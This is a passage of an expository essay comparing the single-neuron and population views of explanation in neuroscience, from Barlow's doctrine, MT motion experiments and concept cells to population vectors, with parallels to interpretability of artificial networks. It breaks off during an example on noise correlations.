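# Single neurons or populations: the dispute over the unit of explanation in neuroscience, and its counterpart in the interpretability of artificial networks

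## Neurons, activity patterns and what counts as an explanation

Neuroscientists try to explain perception, memory, decision and movement by the activity of neurons, or nerve cells, but they disagree about which part of that activity provides the explanation. Some begin with the single neuron and ask what makes it fire. Others think the explanation lies in the pattern of activity across many neurons, and some of these focus on how the pattern changes over time. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language and image models, have a similar disagreement, even though they can read every number inside the system, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list "finding a suitable unit of analysis" among the difficulties of understanding networks with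 hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and they urge the field to borrow from neuroscience, which has struggled with the problem for longer.

### Spikes, firing rates and tuning

A neuron has a small voltage across its outer membrane. When signals from other cells push that voltage past a threshold, the membrane lets sodium ions in and then potassium ions out, and the voltage jumps and falls back in about a millisecond. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, runs down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to the synapses, the junctions where the cell affects other cells. *Mind Causality*, a 2021 article on levels of explanation in the brain, roughly estimates that each neuron has perhaps 20,000 incoming synapses and perhaps 20,000 receiving cells, and sends out one stream of spikes.

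A cell's spikes look much alike, so neuroscientists mostly count them. The firing rate is the number of spikes per unit of time, so a cell that fires twelve times in a fifth of a second has a rate of 60 spikes per second. Since spikes are discrete and irregular, any smooth curve of the rate is an estimate. The two common ways to make this estimate are to average over repeated trials and to blur each spike in time. Ebitz and Hayden (2021) use both in the worked example in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, averaging over ten trials and blurring with a bell-shaped window of 25 milliseconds. Averaging hides differences between trials, and blurring hides the exact timing of spikes.

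Tuning is the way a neuron's activity varies with some property of the stimulus, the task or the movement. A cell in the visual part of the brain might fire 50 times a second when a vertical bar appears, ten times when the bar tilts by 30 degrees and hardly at all when it lies flat. A plot of those rates against the angle is the cell's tuning curve. The same idea extends to movement. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of 2025, writes the activity of neurons in motor cortex, the area of the brain most directly involved in voluntary movement, as

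r(t) = f(m₁(t), m₂(t), …, mₙ(t)),

where r(t) is the response at time t and each m is something measurable outside the brain, such as the activity of a muscle or the speed of the hand. The review adds that real cells in this area mix several such quantities, and time itself, in ways that differ from cell to cell, so that a catalogue of their tuning has not made it easy to say what the area computes.

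### How researchers record neurons

For decades the standard instrument was a single fine electrode. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) pushed a tungsten microelectrode slowly through the visual cortex of the cat while continually showing the animal still and moving shapes. Many cells stay silent until something excites them, so an experimenter who waited for spontaneous spikes would have missed them. An electrode of this kind isolates one cell at a time, so the experimenter has to assemble any picture of a population afterwards, from cells recorded at different times.

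Electrode arrays, grids of electrodes implanted together, removed that limit. MacLean and Hatsopoulos describe how arrays and optical imaging made it routine to record hundreds of neurons at once in awake, behaving animals, with thousands expected. The most common optical method is calcium imaging. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, and an indicator molecule inside the cell glows more brightly as the calcium rises, so a microscope can film a whole field of cells. Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, classes this as an indirect measure of electrical activity. The glow rises and fades much more slowly than a spike, so several quick spikes can merge into one flash. High-density probes record electrical activity instead. Each probe is a thin silicon needle with hundreds of closely spaced contacts, and software compares the size and shape of each spike on neighbouring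 contacts to work out which cell fired it.

Ebitz and Hayden deny that the interest in populations is simply a product of machines that record many neurons at once. They trace the idea to Donald Hebb's "cell assemblies" of the 1940s. In their view, a study can treat its neurons as a population without recording many of them together, and a huge simultaneous recording can still end in a list of single cells. The difference lies in whether the researcher treats the recorded cells as a sample of separate units or as a partial view of one larger pattern.

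### Two claims under one name

Textbooks use "neuron doctrine" for an anatomical claim much older than this dispute. In the middle of the nineteenth century most anatomists held the reticular theory, that nerve fibres fuse into one continuous net. In 1873 Camillo Golgi found that hardening brain tissue in potassium dichromate and then soaking it in silver nitrate stains a small share of its cells black from end to end, against a clear background. According to *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method* (DeFelipe, 2025), Santiago Ramón y Cajal saw such a preparation in Madrid in 1887 and began at once to use the stain. Within a year he published a study of the bird's cerebellum in which he proposed that axons end freely, without fusing with the next cell. Impulses would then have to cross from cell to cell at points of contact. Wilhelm Waldeyer coined the word "neuron" and set out the theory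 in 1891, mostly from other people's findings.

The stain alone could not settle the matter. Parker points out that both camps used it, and Golgi continued to believe in a continuous net. Cajal had other evidence. When an experimenter destroys a group of cells, the degeneration stays within precise limits, which is hard to understand if everything is one continuous structure. Charles Sherrington, who studied spinal reflexes, argued from function that separate cells made it simpler to explain the delay at each junction, the adding up of weak inputs, and inhibition. In the 1950s electron microscopes showed the gap itself, some 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Some neurons do pass current directly to their neighbours through small channels, but the anatomical neuron doctrine, the claim that the nervous system consists of separate cells, has remained accepted since then.

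The anatomical claim about neurons is easily confused with the claim about explanation. According to Scheuerlein, Pape-Köhler and Köckerling (2021), in *Wilhelm Waldeyer*, Cajal, in his last formulation, called each neuron a functional unit as well as an anatomical one, though a microscope cannot show that a neuron is a functional unit. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuron doctrine* combines both ideas in one definition: neurons are the fundamental units of the nervous system, and understanding their activity is enough to understand the brain. The second idea is the neuron doctrine that neuroscientists now argue about. Its best-known form comes from Barlow's 1972 paper on perception, *Single Units and Sensation*.

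Accepting that neurons are separate cells does not commit anyone to treating the single neuron as the unit of explanation. Yuste (2015), in *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, accepts this anatomy but argues that groups of neurons, which he calls ensembles, can form physiological units with properties that emerge only in the group. The rival to the single-neuron view is the population doctrine, which Ebitz and Hayden, citing a 2019 paper by Saxena and Cunningham, define as the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the basic unit of computation. Anatomists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but He and colleagues note that the map was not enough on its own to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. I would not count this as evidence for either doctrine, since a wiring map leaves out the activity of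 both single cells and populations.

### A population's activity as a point

If three neurons fire at 20, 5 and 10 spikes per second at the same moment, those rates, written in order, form a vector. They are also the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each neuron, which neuroscientists call the state space. With a hundred neurons, the space has a hundred axes and can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same. Some researchers use smoothed rates as the vector's entries, and others use raw counts. In *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, for example, each entry can be the number of spikes that one neuron fired.

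The point has properties that no single rate has. Its distance from the origin is √(20² + 5² + 10²), or about 22.9. If all three cells double their rates, the point moves to (40, 10, 20), twice as far from the origin in the same direction. If the first and third cells swap rates, the point moves to (10, 5, 20). The total number of spikes and the distance from the origin stay the same, but the direction changes by about 36 degrees. A downstream cell that added up the three inputs would respond the same way to this state as to the original, but a cell that gave the first neuron a positive weight and the third a negative weight would respond differently.

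Ebitz and Hayden use an experiment by Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust to show that the geometry can be useful in practice. In inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the direction of the vector reflects which object is on the screen. Its length, loosely the summed activity of all the recorded cells, predicts how well the object will be remembered. Ebitz and Hayden point out that a researcher working cell by cell would be unlikely to add up the activity of neurons regardless of which objects they prefer. But the sum can be computed without a state space, so the experiment shows that thinking geometrically helps researchers find good questions, and it leaves open whether the population is the unit of computation.

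As the rates change, the point moves along a path called a trajectory. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay on a neuroscience news site, illustrates this with an imagined person reaching for a cup of coffee while three neurons trace out such a path. In practice the points usually fill only a small part of the space, called the manifold, because the rates of neurons that share inputs rise and fall together. Principal components analysis finds the directions along which the data vary most. Even in Ebitz and Hayden's three-neuron example, one direction accounts for 73 per cent of the variation and two together account for 93 per cent, so a two-dimensional plot loses little of it.

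### Artificial neurons, layers and the residual stream

An artificial neuron is a short formula. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A common choice of f replaces every negative number with zero. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, while the inputs 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which becomes 0. The output a is the neuron's activation, which corresponds to the firing rate of a neuron in a brain but has no spikes or trial-to-trial noise.

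Engineers arrange these neurons in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the outputs of earlier layers. The activations of a layer, listed in order, form an activation vector. This vector is a point in activation space, just as three firing rates are a point in state space.

Current language models are mostly transformers, and their layout adds a complication. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token. Every layer reads from these vectors, computes something and adds the result back:

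new vector = old vector + what the layer computed.

The running sum is called the residual stream. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, it has 768 numbers per token, and twelve layers write to it in turn. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a block of 3,072 artificial neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into scores for the next token. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of each part.

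The 768 numbers in the stream are not the outputs of neurons, so the question of whether to look at single units or at patterns takes two forms in a transformer. The neurons inside the blocks can be inspected one by one, but the stream has only directions, and there is no obvious reason why any one coordinate should mean something on its own.

The neurons in the blocks are often hard to interpret as well. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and his colleagues described one in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so a high activation does not show which of them the picture contains. For this reason, He and colleagues define a feature as a meaningful, interpretable representation, such as an edge detector or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and warn that features need not match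 neurons one to one. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Biological neurons can show a similar property, called mixed selectivity, in which one cell responds to several variables of a task.

### The unit of explanation

The unit of explanation is what a neuroscientist cites first when explaining why a behaviour occurs. Suppose a monkey reaches to the left. One neuroscientist says that cells tuned to leftward movement fired strongly. A colleague with the same recordings says that the joint activity of the brain area had reached a state that the spinal cord turns into a leftward reach, and that many of the cells involved have no clear tuning. Both may predict the reach equally well, but they disagree about what would have to change for the monkey to reach to the right.

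Choosing a unit is different from choosing a level of analysis, though the two are often confused. The vision researcher David Marr distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He et al. illustrate these levels with a model that completes sentences. The claim that it completes them grammatically is about the computation. The claim that it finds the subject, then the subject's number, then a matching verb is about the procedure, and the claim that certain neurons encode the number is about the parts. People can agree on the whole procedure and still disagree about whether the parts worth naming are neurons, directions or circuits.

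The Transmitter's essay calls the opposition between manifolds and single neurons a false dichotomy. It treats the neuron as a fundamental computational unit, but holds that the processes that guide behaviour exist at the level of the population, so a description of them has to start there. *Mind Causality* defends the neuron as a computational level of its own, arguing that whatever a neuron computes shows up in its single stream of spikes. These positions are closer than they sound. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2023) helps identify where a real disagreement remains by distinguishing weak and strong versions of the population view. Weak versions treat trajectories and manifolds as compact descriptions of many interacting parts. Strong versions treat them as complete explanations that make identifying the parts unnecessary, or at least much less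 important. Only the strong versions contradict the view that neurons and their synapses come first in explanation.

A good fit to the data does not settle which explanation is right. Parker recalls that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, whose equations describe the spike very accurately, warned that the equations' success was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Ebitz and Hayden make a similar point about decoding, the recovery of a variable from recorded activity. Experimenters can decode the value of an option from many brain regions, but the signal may be a by-product of making the choice, and later stages of processing may not use it.

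Researchers therefore intervene. In 1870, Fritsch and Hitzig stimulated the exposed cortex of awake dogs and saw movements, and neuroscientists now stimulate or silence chosen cells with light. Three interventions are standard in artificial networks. Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average, to see how the output changes. Patching copies a part's activity on one input into the same part while the network processes another. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations as the network runs, to push the output in a particular direction.

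In neuroscience, the proposed units of explanation are the single neuron, the population, and the change in population activity over time. For artificial networks, they are the features in a learned dictionary, the circuits that connect a network's parts, and the geometry and dynamics of whole activation patterns. The single-neuron view is the oldest, and the others developed largely in response to it.

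## The single-neuron view: Barlow's doctrine and the recording tradition

The single-neuron view began with recordings from the frog's eye. Ganglion cells carry the output of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to the brain. Horace Barlow recorded from them in the early 1950s and described some as "bug detectors", but few people took notice, as Gross (2002) recalls in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues at MIT reported five classes of ganglion cell in the frog, each of which responded to a different pattern of light in space and time. Cells of one class fired when a small dark object moved in their part of the visual field, much as a fly would.

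In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) admits that he did not believe much of this at first, and was especially surprised that some cells fired for movement in one direction and not the other. Then he remembered seeing a few such cells himself while testing the idea that each eye's ganglion cells respond only to movement in the direction that a frog's eyes follow. Most of them preferred a different direction, so he used them to reject the idea and thought no more about them. In 1963 he and Hill found directional cells in the rabbit's retina. His recordings with William Levick showed that these cells kept the same preferred direction over a wide range of background brightness, whether the moving spot was brighter or darker than the background. Such a cell is poor at measuring light but good at detecting one kind of event, which Barlow called its trigger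 feature.

### From oriented edges to faces

The next findings came from the cat's visual cortex. In his 1981 Nobel lecture, Hubel describes how he and Torsten Wiesel started from Stephen Kuffler's work on the cat's retina. Kuffler had found that each ganglion cell responds to light in a small patch of the visual scene, its receptive field, and that light in the centre of the patch has the opposite effect to light in the surround. Hubel and Wiesel therefore tried spots of light on cortical cells, with little success, until one cell fired vigorously as they pushed a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, not to the spot.

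Hubel and Wiesel found simple cells, which fired to a bar or edge at one angle and in one place, and complex cells, which fired to the right angle anywhere within a larger region. They proposed that the brain builds complex cells from simple ones. A simple cell adds up inputs from cells whose receptive fields lie along a line and fires well only when most of them are active, roughly like a logical "and". A complex cell takes inputs from many simple cells with the same angle but different positions, and any of them can drive it, like an "or". Barlow thought it odd that one operation, adding up inputs, should do both jobs. He and Levick preferred a scheme for the rabbit's retina in which inhibitory cells veto unwanted responses, so that a cell fires for (A or B or C) and not (D or E). With either scheme, repeating the steps over several stages could produce cells tuned to increasingly complicated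 things.

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski took this idea further than anyone else. According to Gross, he combined Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy with evidence that damage to the lower part of a monkey's temporal lobe impairs its ability to tell objects apart by sight, and that some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognise one class of things, such as faces. Konorski predicted that single cells, which he called "gnostic" neurons, would respond to a face, a hand or an emotional expression, and that the cells for each class would be grouped in their own area of cortex. Destroying the area for faces would leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise other things.

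Lettvin proposed a similar idea as a joke in a lecture course in the late 1960s. He told of a neurosurgeon who found some 18,000 cells that responded only to a mother and removed them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still understood what a mother was, but he no longer had any concept of his own mother. The surgeon then moved on to grandmother cells, which gave the idea its name. Gross defines a grandmother cell as one that responds to a single percept or concept. There may be many such cells for the same grandmother, provided they all respond alike.

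From 1969 onwards, Gross and his colleagues at MIT reported cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and to faces. Konorski took them as confirmation of his theory, but Gross is more cautious. He thinks a particular face is probably coded by a group of cells, because even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of faces, and different cells depend on different aspects of a face. He also argues that many cells prefer faces because monkeys need to tell them apart and they closely resemble one another, while few cells prefer bananas because monkeys have little need to recognise individual ones.

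### Barlow's five dogmas

Barlow's 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation* drew on this material to state a general position in five "dogmas", a word he used knowing that they were speculative.

Barlow's first dogma states that understanding the nervous system requires looking at interactions between cells, because behaviour depends on the organised pattern of those interactions. This rules out explanations that start from molecules or from something larger than cells, such as electrical fields spread across the cortex. Barlow added that nothing else in the brain monitors or controls the cells' activity. Most supporters of the population doctrine could accept much of this, since they also study patterns of interactions among cells.

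Barlow next claims that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. The cortex has far more visual cells than the optic nerve has fibres, but at any moment most of them should be quiet. If this is right, the brain does not use a dense code, in which every stimulus drives most of the cells to some intermediate level and only the full set of firing rates carries the message.

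Barlow's third dogma is that development and experience match trigger features to redundant patterns, meaning parts of the input that occur together more often than they would by chance. An edge is one example, since light and dark points in natural scenes tend to line up. A single cell that signals an edge replaces many separate signals about points. If Barlow was right, trigger features should depend partly on what the animal has seen. He had some evidence for this. In *Development of the Brain Depends on the Visual Environment*, Blakemore and Cooper (1970) reported that kittens raised among stripes of a single orientation had hardly any cortical cells tuned to the orientation at right angles.

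Most people use "the neuron doctrine" to mean Barlow's fourth dogma. It holds that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of the many high-level neurons, each of which stands for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word stands for. The dogma rules out both a single cell at the top of the hierarchy that represents the whole perception and the idea that individual cells mean nothing unless they are all read together.

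Lastly, in Barlow's doctrine, a high firing rate means high certainty that the cell's trigger feature is present. The rate does not measure brightness or indicate which of several things is there. Barlow worked out the idea in 1969 for a cell that detects an increase in light. Suppose the cell has adapted to an average of 100 photons per unit of time. If 110 arrive, the evidence of a change is weak, because chance alone would produce a count that high about 17 per cent of the time. If 130 arrive, that probability falls to about 0.2 per cent. Barlow took the negative logarithm of the probability as the certainty signal, so the cell's output would be about 0.8 for 110 photons and about 2.7 for 130. He and Levick found that ganglion cells in the cat behaved somewhat like this, except that their average rate levelled off at around 100 spikes per second.

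Barlow's cells differ from grandmother cells in that it takes several to represent a percept. Gross reports that Barlow thought one cell could not represent all the dimensions of a percept, such as a particular grandmother, smiling, in profile, by the window. He proposed that a small number of cells would do so together. He called them cardinal cells, a joke about the "pontifical" cell to which William James had attached consciousness in 1890, since there are more cardinals than popes and they rank lower. Each cardinal cell, like a word, takes part in many combinations. A thousand grandmother cells can represent at most a thousand things, whereas a thousand cardinal cells, five active at a time, allow about eight trillion combinations, although many would correspond to nothing an animal ever sees. Large capacity is the advantage usually claimed for populations, and Barlow's scheme provides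 it while keeping each active cell meaningful by itself. He therefore disagreed with the population doctrine about whether a single cell's firing has a definite meaning, and about how few cells are active.

### One neuron against the whole monkey

Barlow's argument made it reasonable to ask how much of an animal's judgement a single cell could account for. Most earlier comparisons used neural responses and behaviour from different animals, often under different conditions. Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989), in *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, measured both in the same monkey on the same trials. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex where more than 90 per cent of cells are tuned to the direction of movement.

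The monkey watched a cloud of short-lived dots. Some of them reappeared at a fixed distance and direction from their previous position, and the rest reappeared at random. The share that moved together, called the correlation, set the difficulty. At the low correlations used near threshold, hardly any dot kept its direction for more than two steps, so the monkey had to combine evidence across space and time (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992, *The Analysis of Visual Motion*). For each cell they recorded, the experimenters placed the dots over its receptive field, set them to its preferred speed, and moved them in its preferred direction or the opposite one, known as the null direction. After one or two seconds the monkey looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right.

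The experimenters needed a way to turn a neuron's spike counts into choices like those a monkey makes. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, imagine an observer who compares the recorded cell with an "antineuron", identical except that it prefers the opposite direction, and picks the preferred direction of whichever fires more. The recorded cell's responses to the opposite, or null, direction serve as the antineuron's responses. The chance of a correct choice is the chance that a count drawn at random from the preferred-direction trials exceeds one drawn from the null-direction trials, with ties split evenly. Suppose the cell fires 40, 50 or 60 spikes equally often for its preferred direction, and 30, 40 or 50 for the null direction. Of the nine possible pairs, the preferred count wins six and ties two, so the observer is right 7/9 (78 per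 cent) of the time.

Repeating this at each correlation c gives a curve, to which they fitted a function of the form

p(c) = 1 − ½ exp[−(c/α)^β],

where β sets the steepness and α is the threshold. When c equals α, the formula gives 1 − ½e⁻¹, or about 82 per cent correct, which is why they defined the threshold at that level. They fitted the same function to the monkey's choices.

In one example cell, the responses to the two directions barely overlapped when 12.8 per cent of the dots moved together, and could not be told apart at 0.8 per cent. The cell's threshold was 4.4 per cent and the monkey's was 6.1 per cent, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Of 60 cells in two monkeys, 76 per cent had thresholds within a factor of two of the animal's. Britten and colleagues extended the sample to 216 cells in three monkeys and reached the same conclusion, with an average ratio of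 the two thresholds close to one. These results show what a single neuron can do in its best conditions, because the experimenters chose a task with a display that suited each neuron and gave cells without direction tuning as little useful information as possible.

### Why the monkey does no better

If one cell performs as well as the monkey, and the monkey has many such cells, the monkey ought to do much better than any one of them, because averaging their responses should partly cancel the noise. With N equally good cells whose noise is independent, the threshold should fall by a factor of √N, so a hundred cells together would be ten times as sensitive as one.

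Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, describe two accounts of how the activity of sensory neurons determines a behavioural threshold. Barlow's lower envelope principle holds that the most sensitive class of cell for a given stimulus sets the threshold, and that the rest make little difference. The first evidence for it came from studies of touch. When Vernon Mountcastle and his colleagues applied vibrations to the skin, one kind of nerve fibre was most sensitive at low frequencies and another at high frequencies, and the behavioural threshold followed whichever was more sensitive. Under this principle, extra cells help only by giving more chances that one of them will detect the stimulus. Pooling models add signals before the decision, so several weak signals can produce a detection that none of them would have produced alone.

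Pooling can still fit the MT results if the cells share some of their noise. In several studies of visual cortex, the spike counts of neighbouring cells rose and fell together from trial to trial, with correlations mostly between 0.05 and 0.20. Averaging does not remove noise that the cells have in common. If every pair has correlation ρ, the gain in sensitivity over one cell is √(N / (1 + ρ(N − 1))), which gives these values:

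| Cells pooled | No correlation | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Pooling more than about a hundred cells adds almost nothing. Measurements of temperature sense had raised the same problem in the 1970s. About 50 to 70 temperature-sensitive fibres served the patch of skin under the probe, yet people performed as if they were averaging only 16 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 among 50 fibres would account for the difference.

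In the table, the monkey still does two to four times worse than it should. Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996), in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, simulated the decision from the recorded MT responses, and could match the behaviour if the pool also included less sensitive cells and the pooling step added noise. So a large, inefficient pool explains the thresholds as well as a few excellent cells do. Parker and Newsome describe the same ambiguity for contrast sensitivity in the visual cortex, where Geisler and Albrecht fitted the behaviour equally well with the best single cells and with an optimal pool scaled down for inefficiency. The match between neuron and monkey therefore doesn't show how many neurons the monkey uses.

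### Concept cells in people

Surgeons sometimes implant fine electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to look at pictures while the electrodes are in place. Gross (2002) cited such recordings of cells in the human hippocampus, a memory structure deep in the temporal lobe, that responded to particular faces. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) tested whether such cells respond to the person or only to a particular picture. They showed each patient about 90 images of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, then several different views of whatever had produced a response.

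Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 units in eight patients, some of them single cells and some small clusters that the electrode could not separate. Of the 993, 132 responded to at least one picture, typically to only about 3 per cent of the pictures shown. Fifty-one of the 132 responded to different views of the same thing, which was a person for 38 units, a landmark for six, an animal for five and an object for two. One unit fired to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another fired to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, photographs of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name, which have almost nothing in common as images.

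The experimenters argued that these are not the grandmother cells of Lettvin's story, though they look like them. If each cell responded to only one thing, finding it among ninety pictures shown in a morning would be an extraordinary coincidence, so each cell probably responds to other things that nobody showed. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov, Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2006) estimated that a given picture activates roughly half a per cent of the cells in the region, after allowing for the limited numbers of pictures and cells. The region has about a billion cells, so about five million would respond to one concept, or a little over two million on a lower estimate. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each cell would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. Gross's definition of a grandmother cell allows any number of cells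 to respond to the same concept, but it does not allow one cell to respond to 50 to 150 concepts.

Later work suggests that these cells are more abstract, and perhaps less selective, than first reported. Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit encoding of multimodal percepts by single neurons in the human brain*, found cells that responded to a person's picture, written name and spoken name. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, taught patients to associate a person with a place, and within a few trials many cells that had fired to one began to fire to the other as well. Such cells seem to take part in memories about a person rather than only detecting a face. How sparsely they respond is less certain. Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single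 Neurons in the Human Brain*, had patients tell objects apart in a single, more natural session and found that the average cell in the hippocampus and amygdala encoded 26 per cent of the objects. They suspected that repeated viewing in the earlier experiments had made the cells more selective. The results could also differ because of the statistical criterion for a response, which is strict in the concept-cell studies.

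### Selective cells and the cells the brain uses

All these findings rest on selectivity, and there is an old objection to drawing conclusions about perception from it. A cell that responds to faces may be one of thousands that carry the same information, or later stages of the brain may not use its output.

The recording tradition has itself produced examples of the second problem. Parker and Newsome describe how Vallbo and Johansson recorded from single touch fibres in the hands of conscious volunteers. On the fingertip, a fibre's threshold closely matched the person's own. In the crease of the palm, the fibre was just as sensitive, but the person needed a dent in the skin about ten times as deep to feel it, so the person could not use information that the fibre carried. Hedges, Gartshteyn and colleagues (2011) found a similar case even in MT. Their paper, *Dissociation of Neuronal and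 Psychophysical Responses to Local and Global Motion*, used displays in which small local movements and the movement of the whole pattern could go in different directions. MT cells followed only the local movements, while people under similar conditions saw the pattern move as a whole.

Parker and Newsome accept that selectivity is not enough and propose seven further tests. The experimenter should measure cells and behaviour in comparable ways. The cells should carry the relevant signal during the task, and the signal should be reliable enough to explain the animal's precision. Random fluctuations in the cells' firing should predict the animal's judgements when the stimulus stays the same. Stimulating the cells should change the judgements, and removing the cells should impair the judgements, at least briefly. Finally, the cells' firing should not depend on which movement the animal uses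 to answer.

MT meets these criteria well for motion direction. When Newsome and his colleagues injected a toxin into a small part of MT, the monkeys' motion thresholds rose three- to eightfold in the matching part of the visual field, but they judged the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. The monkeys recovered within a week. Losing all of MT on one side caused a smaller but permanent deficit, so other pathways can only partly compensate. Electrically stimulating small clusters of MT cells also biased the monkeys' choices.

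However, the tests are worded for "some neuron or set of neurons", so a large pool can pass every one of them. They are much stronger evidence that the brain uses these cells than that individual cells matter. The test of random fluctuations illustrates this best. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons in macaque MT*, compared pairs of trials with the same stimulus but opposite choices. In about 56 per cent of pairs, the cell fired more on the trial in which the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction, against 50 per cent by chance. This effect is small, but it would be smaller still if the monkey averaged thousands of cells with independent noise, because each cell would then have little influence on the total. The effect is possible because the noise is shared. When one MT cell fires a little more than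 usual, many of its neighbours do too, so a recording from one cell reflects part of the whole pool's activity.

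## The population view: information carried jointly by many neurons

Pooling the MT cells in the dot experiments helps mainly because the cells carry similar signals, so averaging cancels some of their noise. A group of neurons can also carry information that none of its members carries alone, and the case for the population view rests largely on the claim that this is common in the brain.

### Hebb's assemblies and the population vector

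In 1949, when nobody could record from more than a few neurons at once, the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain works with groups of cells, which he called cell assemblies. He built on the work of Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had argued in the 1930s that many neurons connect in closed loops, so activity could keep circulating after the stimulus had gone. Hebb added the rule that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the synapse between them grows stronger. Cells that are often active together would therefore bind into an assembly, and exciting some of them would excite the rest. On this account, a memory is the activity of an assembly. One cell may belong to several assemblies, so its firing alone does not identify the memory. Hebb's assemblies consisted of particular cells joined by particular synapses, but some later versions of the population view treat the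 particular cells and synapses as secondary.

The best-known early method for reading a variable out of a population came from studies of reaching. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal population coding of movement direction*, asked how a monkey can control its arm precisely when single cells in the arm area of motor cortex are only broadly tuned to direction. Each cell fires fastest for reaches in one preferred direction, and its firing rate falls off approximately as the cosine of the angle from that direction.

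In a simple example, four cells prefer reaches at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where 0 is rightward and 90 is upward. Each fires at 20 + 10 cos(difference) spikes per second, where the difference is the angle between the reach and the cell's preferred direction. When the monkey reaches at 30 degrees, each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its rate from 20. If the rate falls below 20, the arrow points the opposite way.

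| Preferred direction | Rate | Change from 20 | Rightward part | Upward part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

The arrows add up to 17.3 rightward and 10 upward. The angle whose tangent is 10/17.3 is 30 degrees, the direction of the reach. No single cell's firing rate could have identified that direction. The cell that prefers 90 degrees, for example, fires at 25 for reaches at both 30 and 150 degrees.

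Georgopoulos and his colleagues called the sum the population vector, and found that it pointed close to the direction in which the monkey moved its arm. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, worked out the method for 475 tuned cells and movements in three dimensions. They claimed only that this is a code by which the population "could determine uniquely" the direction, which leaves open whether the spinal cord adds up arrows in this way. The simple sum also depends on an even spread of preferred directions. If a second cell preferring 0 degrees joined the four above, the vector would point to 21 degrees, and correcting it would require weighting the cells unequally.

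The population vector is a mild form of the population view, since each cell still has a preferred direction that is meaningful on its own. Barlow could have accepted that several cells represent a reach together, but he would have objected to so many being active at once. He would also have objected to a cell's firing rate reflecting how close the reach is to its preferred direction, because he thought the rate should express certainty.

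### When shared noise helps

A stronger argument comes from the noise that neurons share from trial to trial. The noise correlation between two cells measures how much they share. This noise was a problem in the MT work, but whether it is harmful in general depends on how the correlation relates to the cells' tuning.

Suppose an observer must tell stimulus A from stimulus B. One neuron averages 22 spikes for A and 18 for B, and another averages 18 for A and 22 for B. Each count has a standard deviation of 4. The usual measure of how well a signal separates two stimuli is d′ (d-prime), the difference in average divided by the standard deviation, so either neuron alone has d′ = 4/4 = 1.

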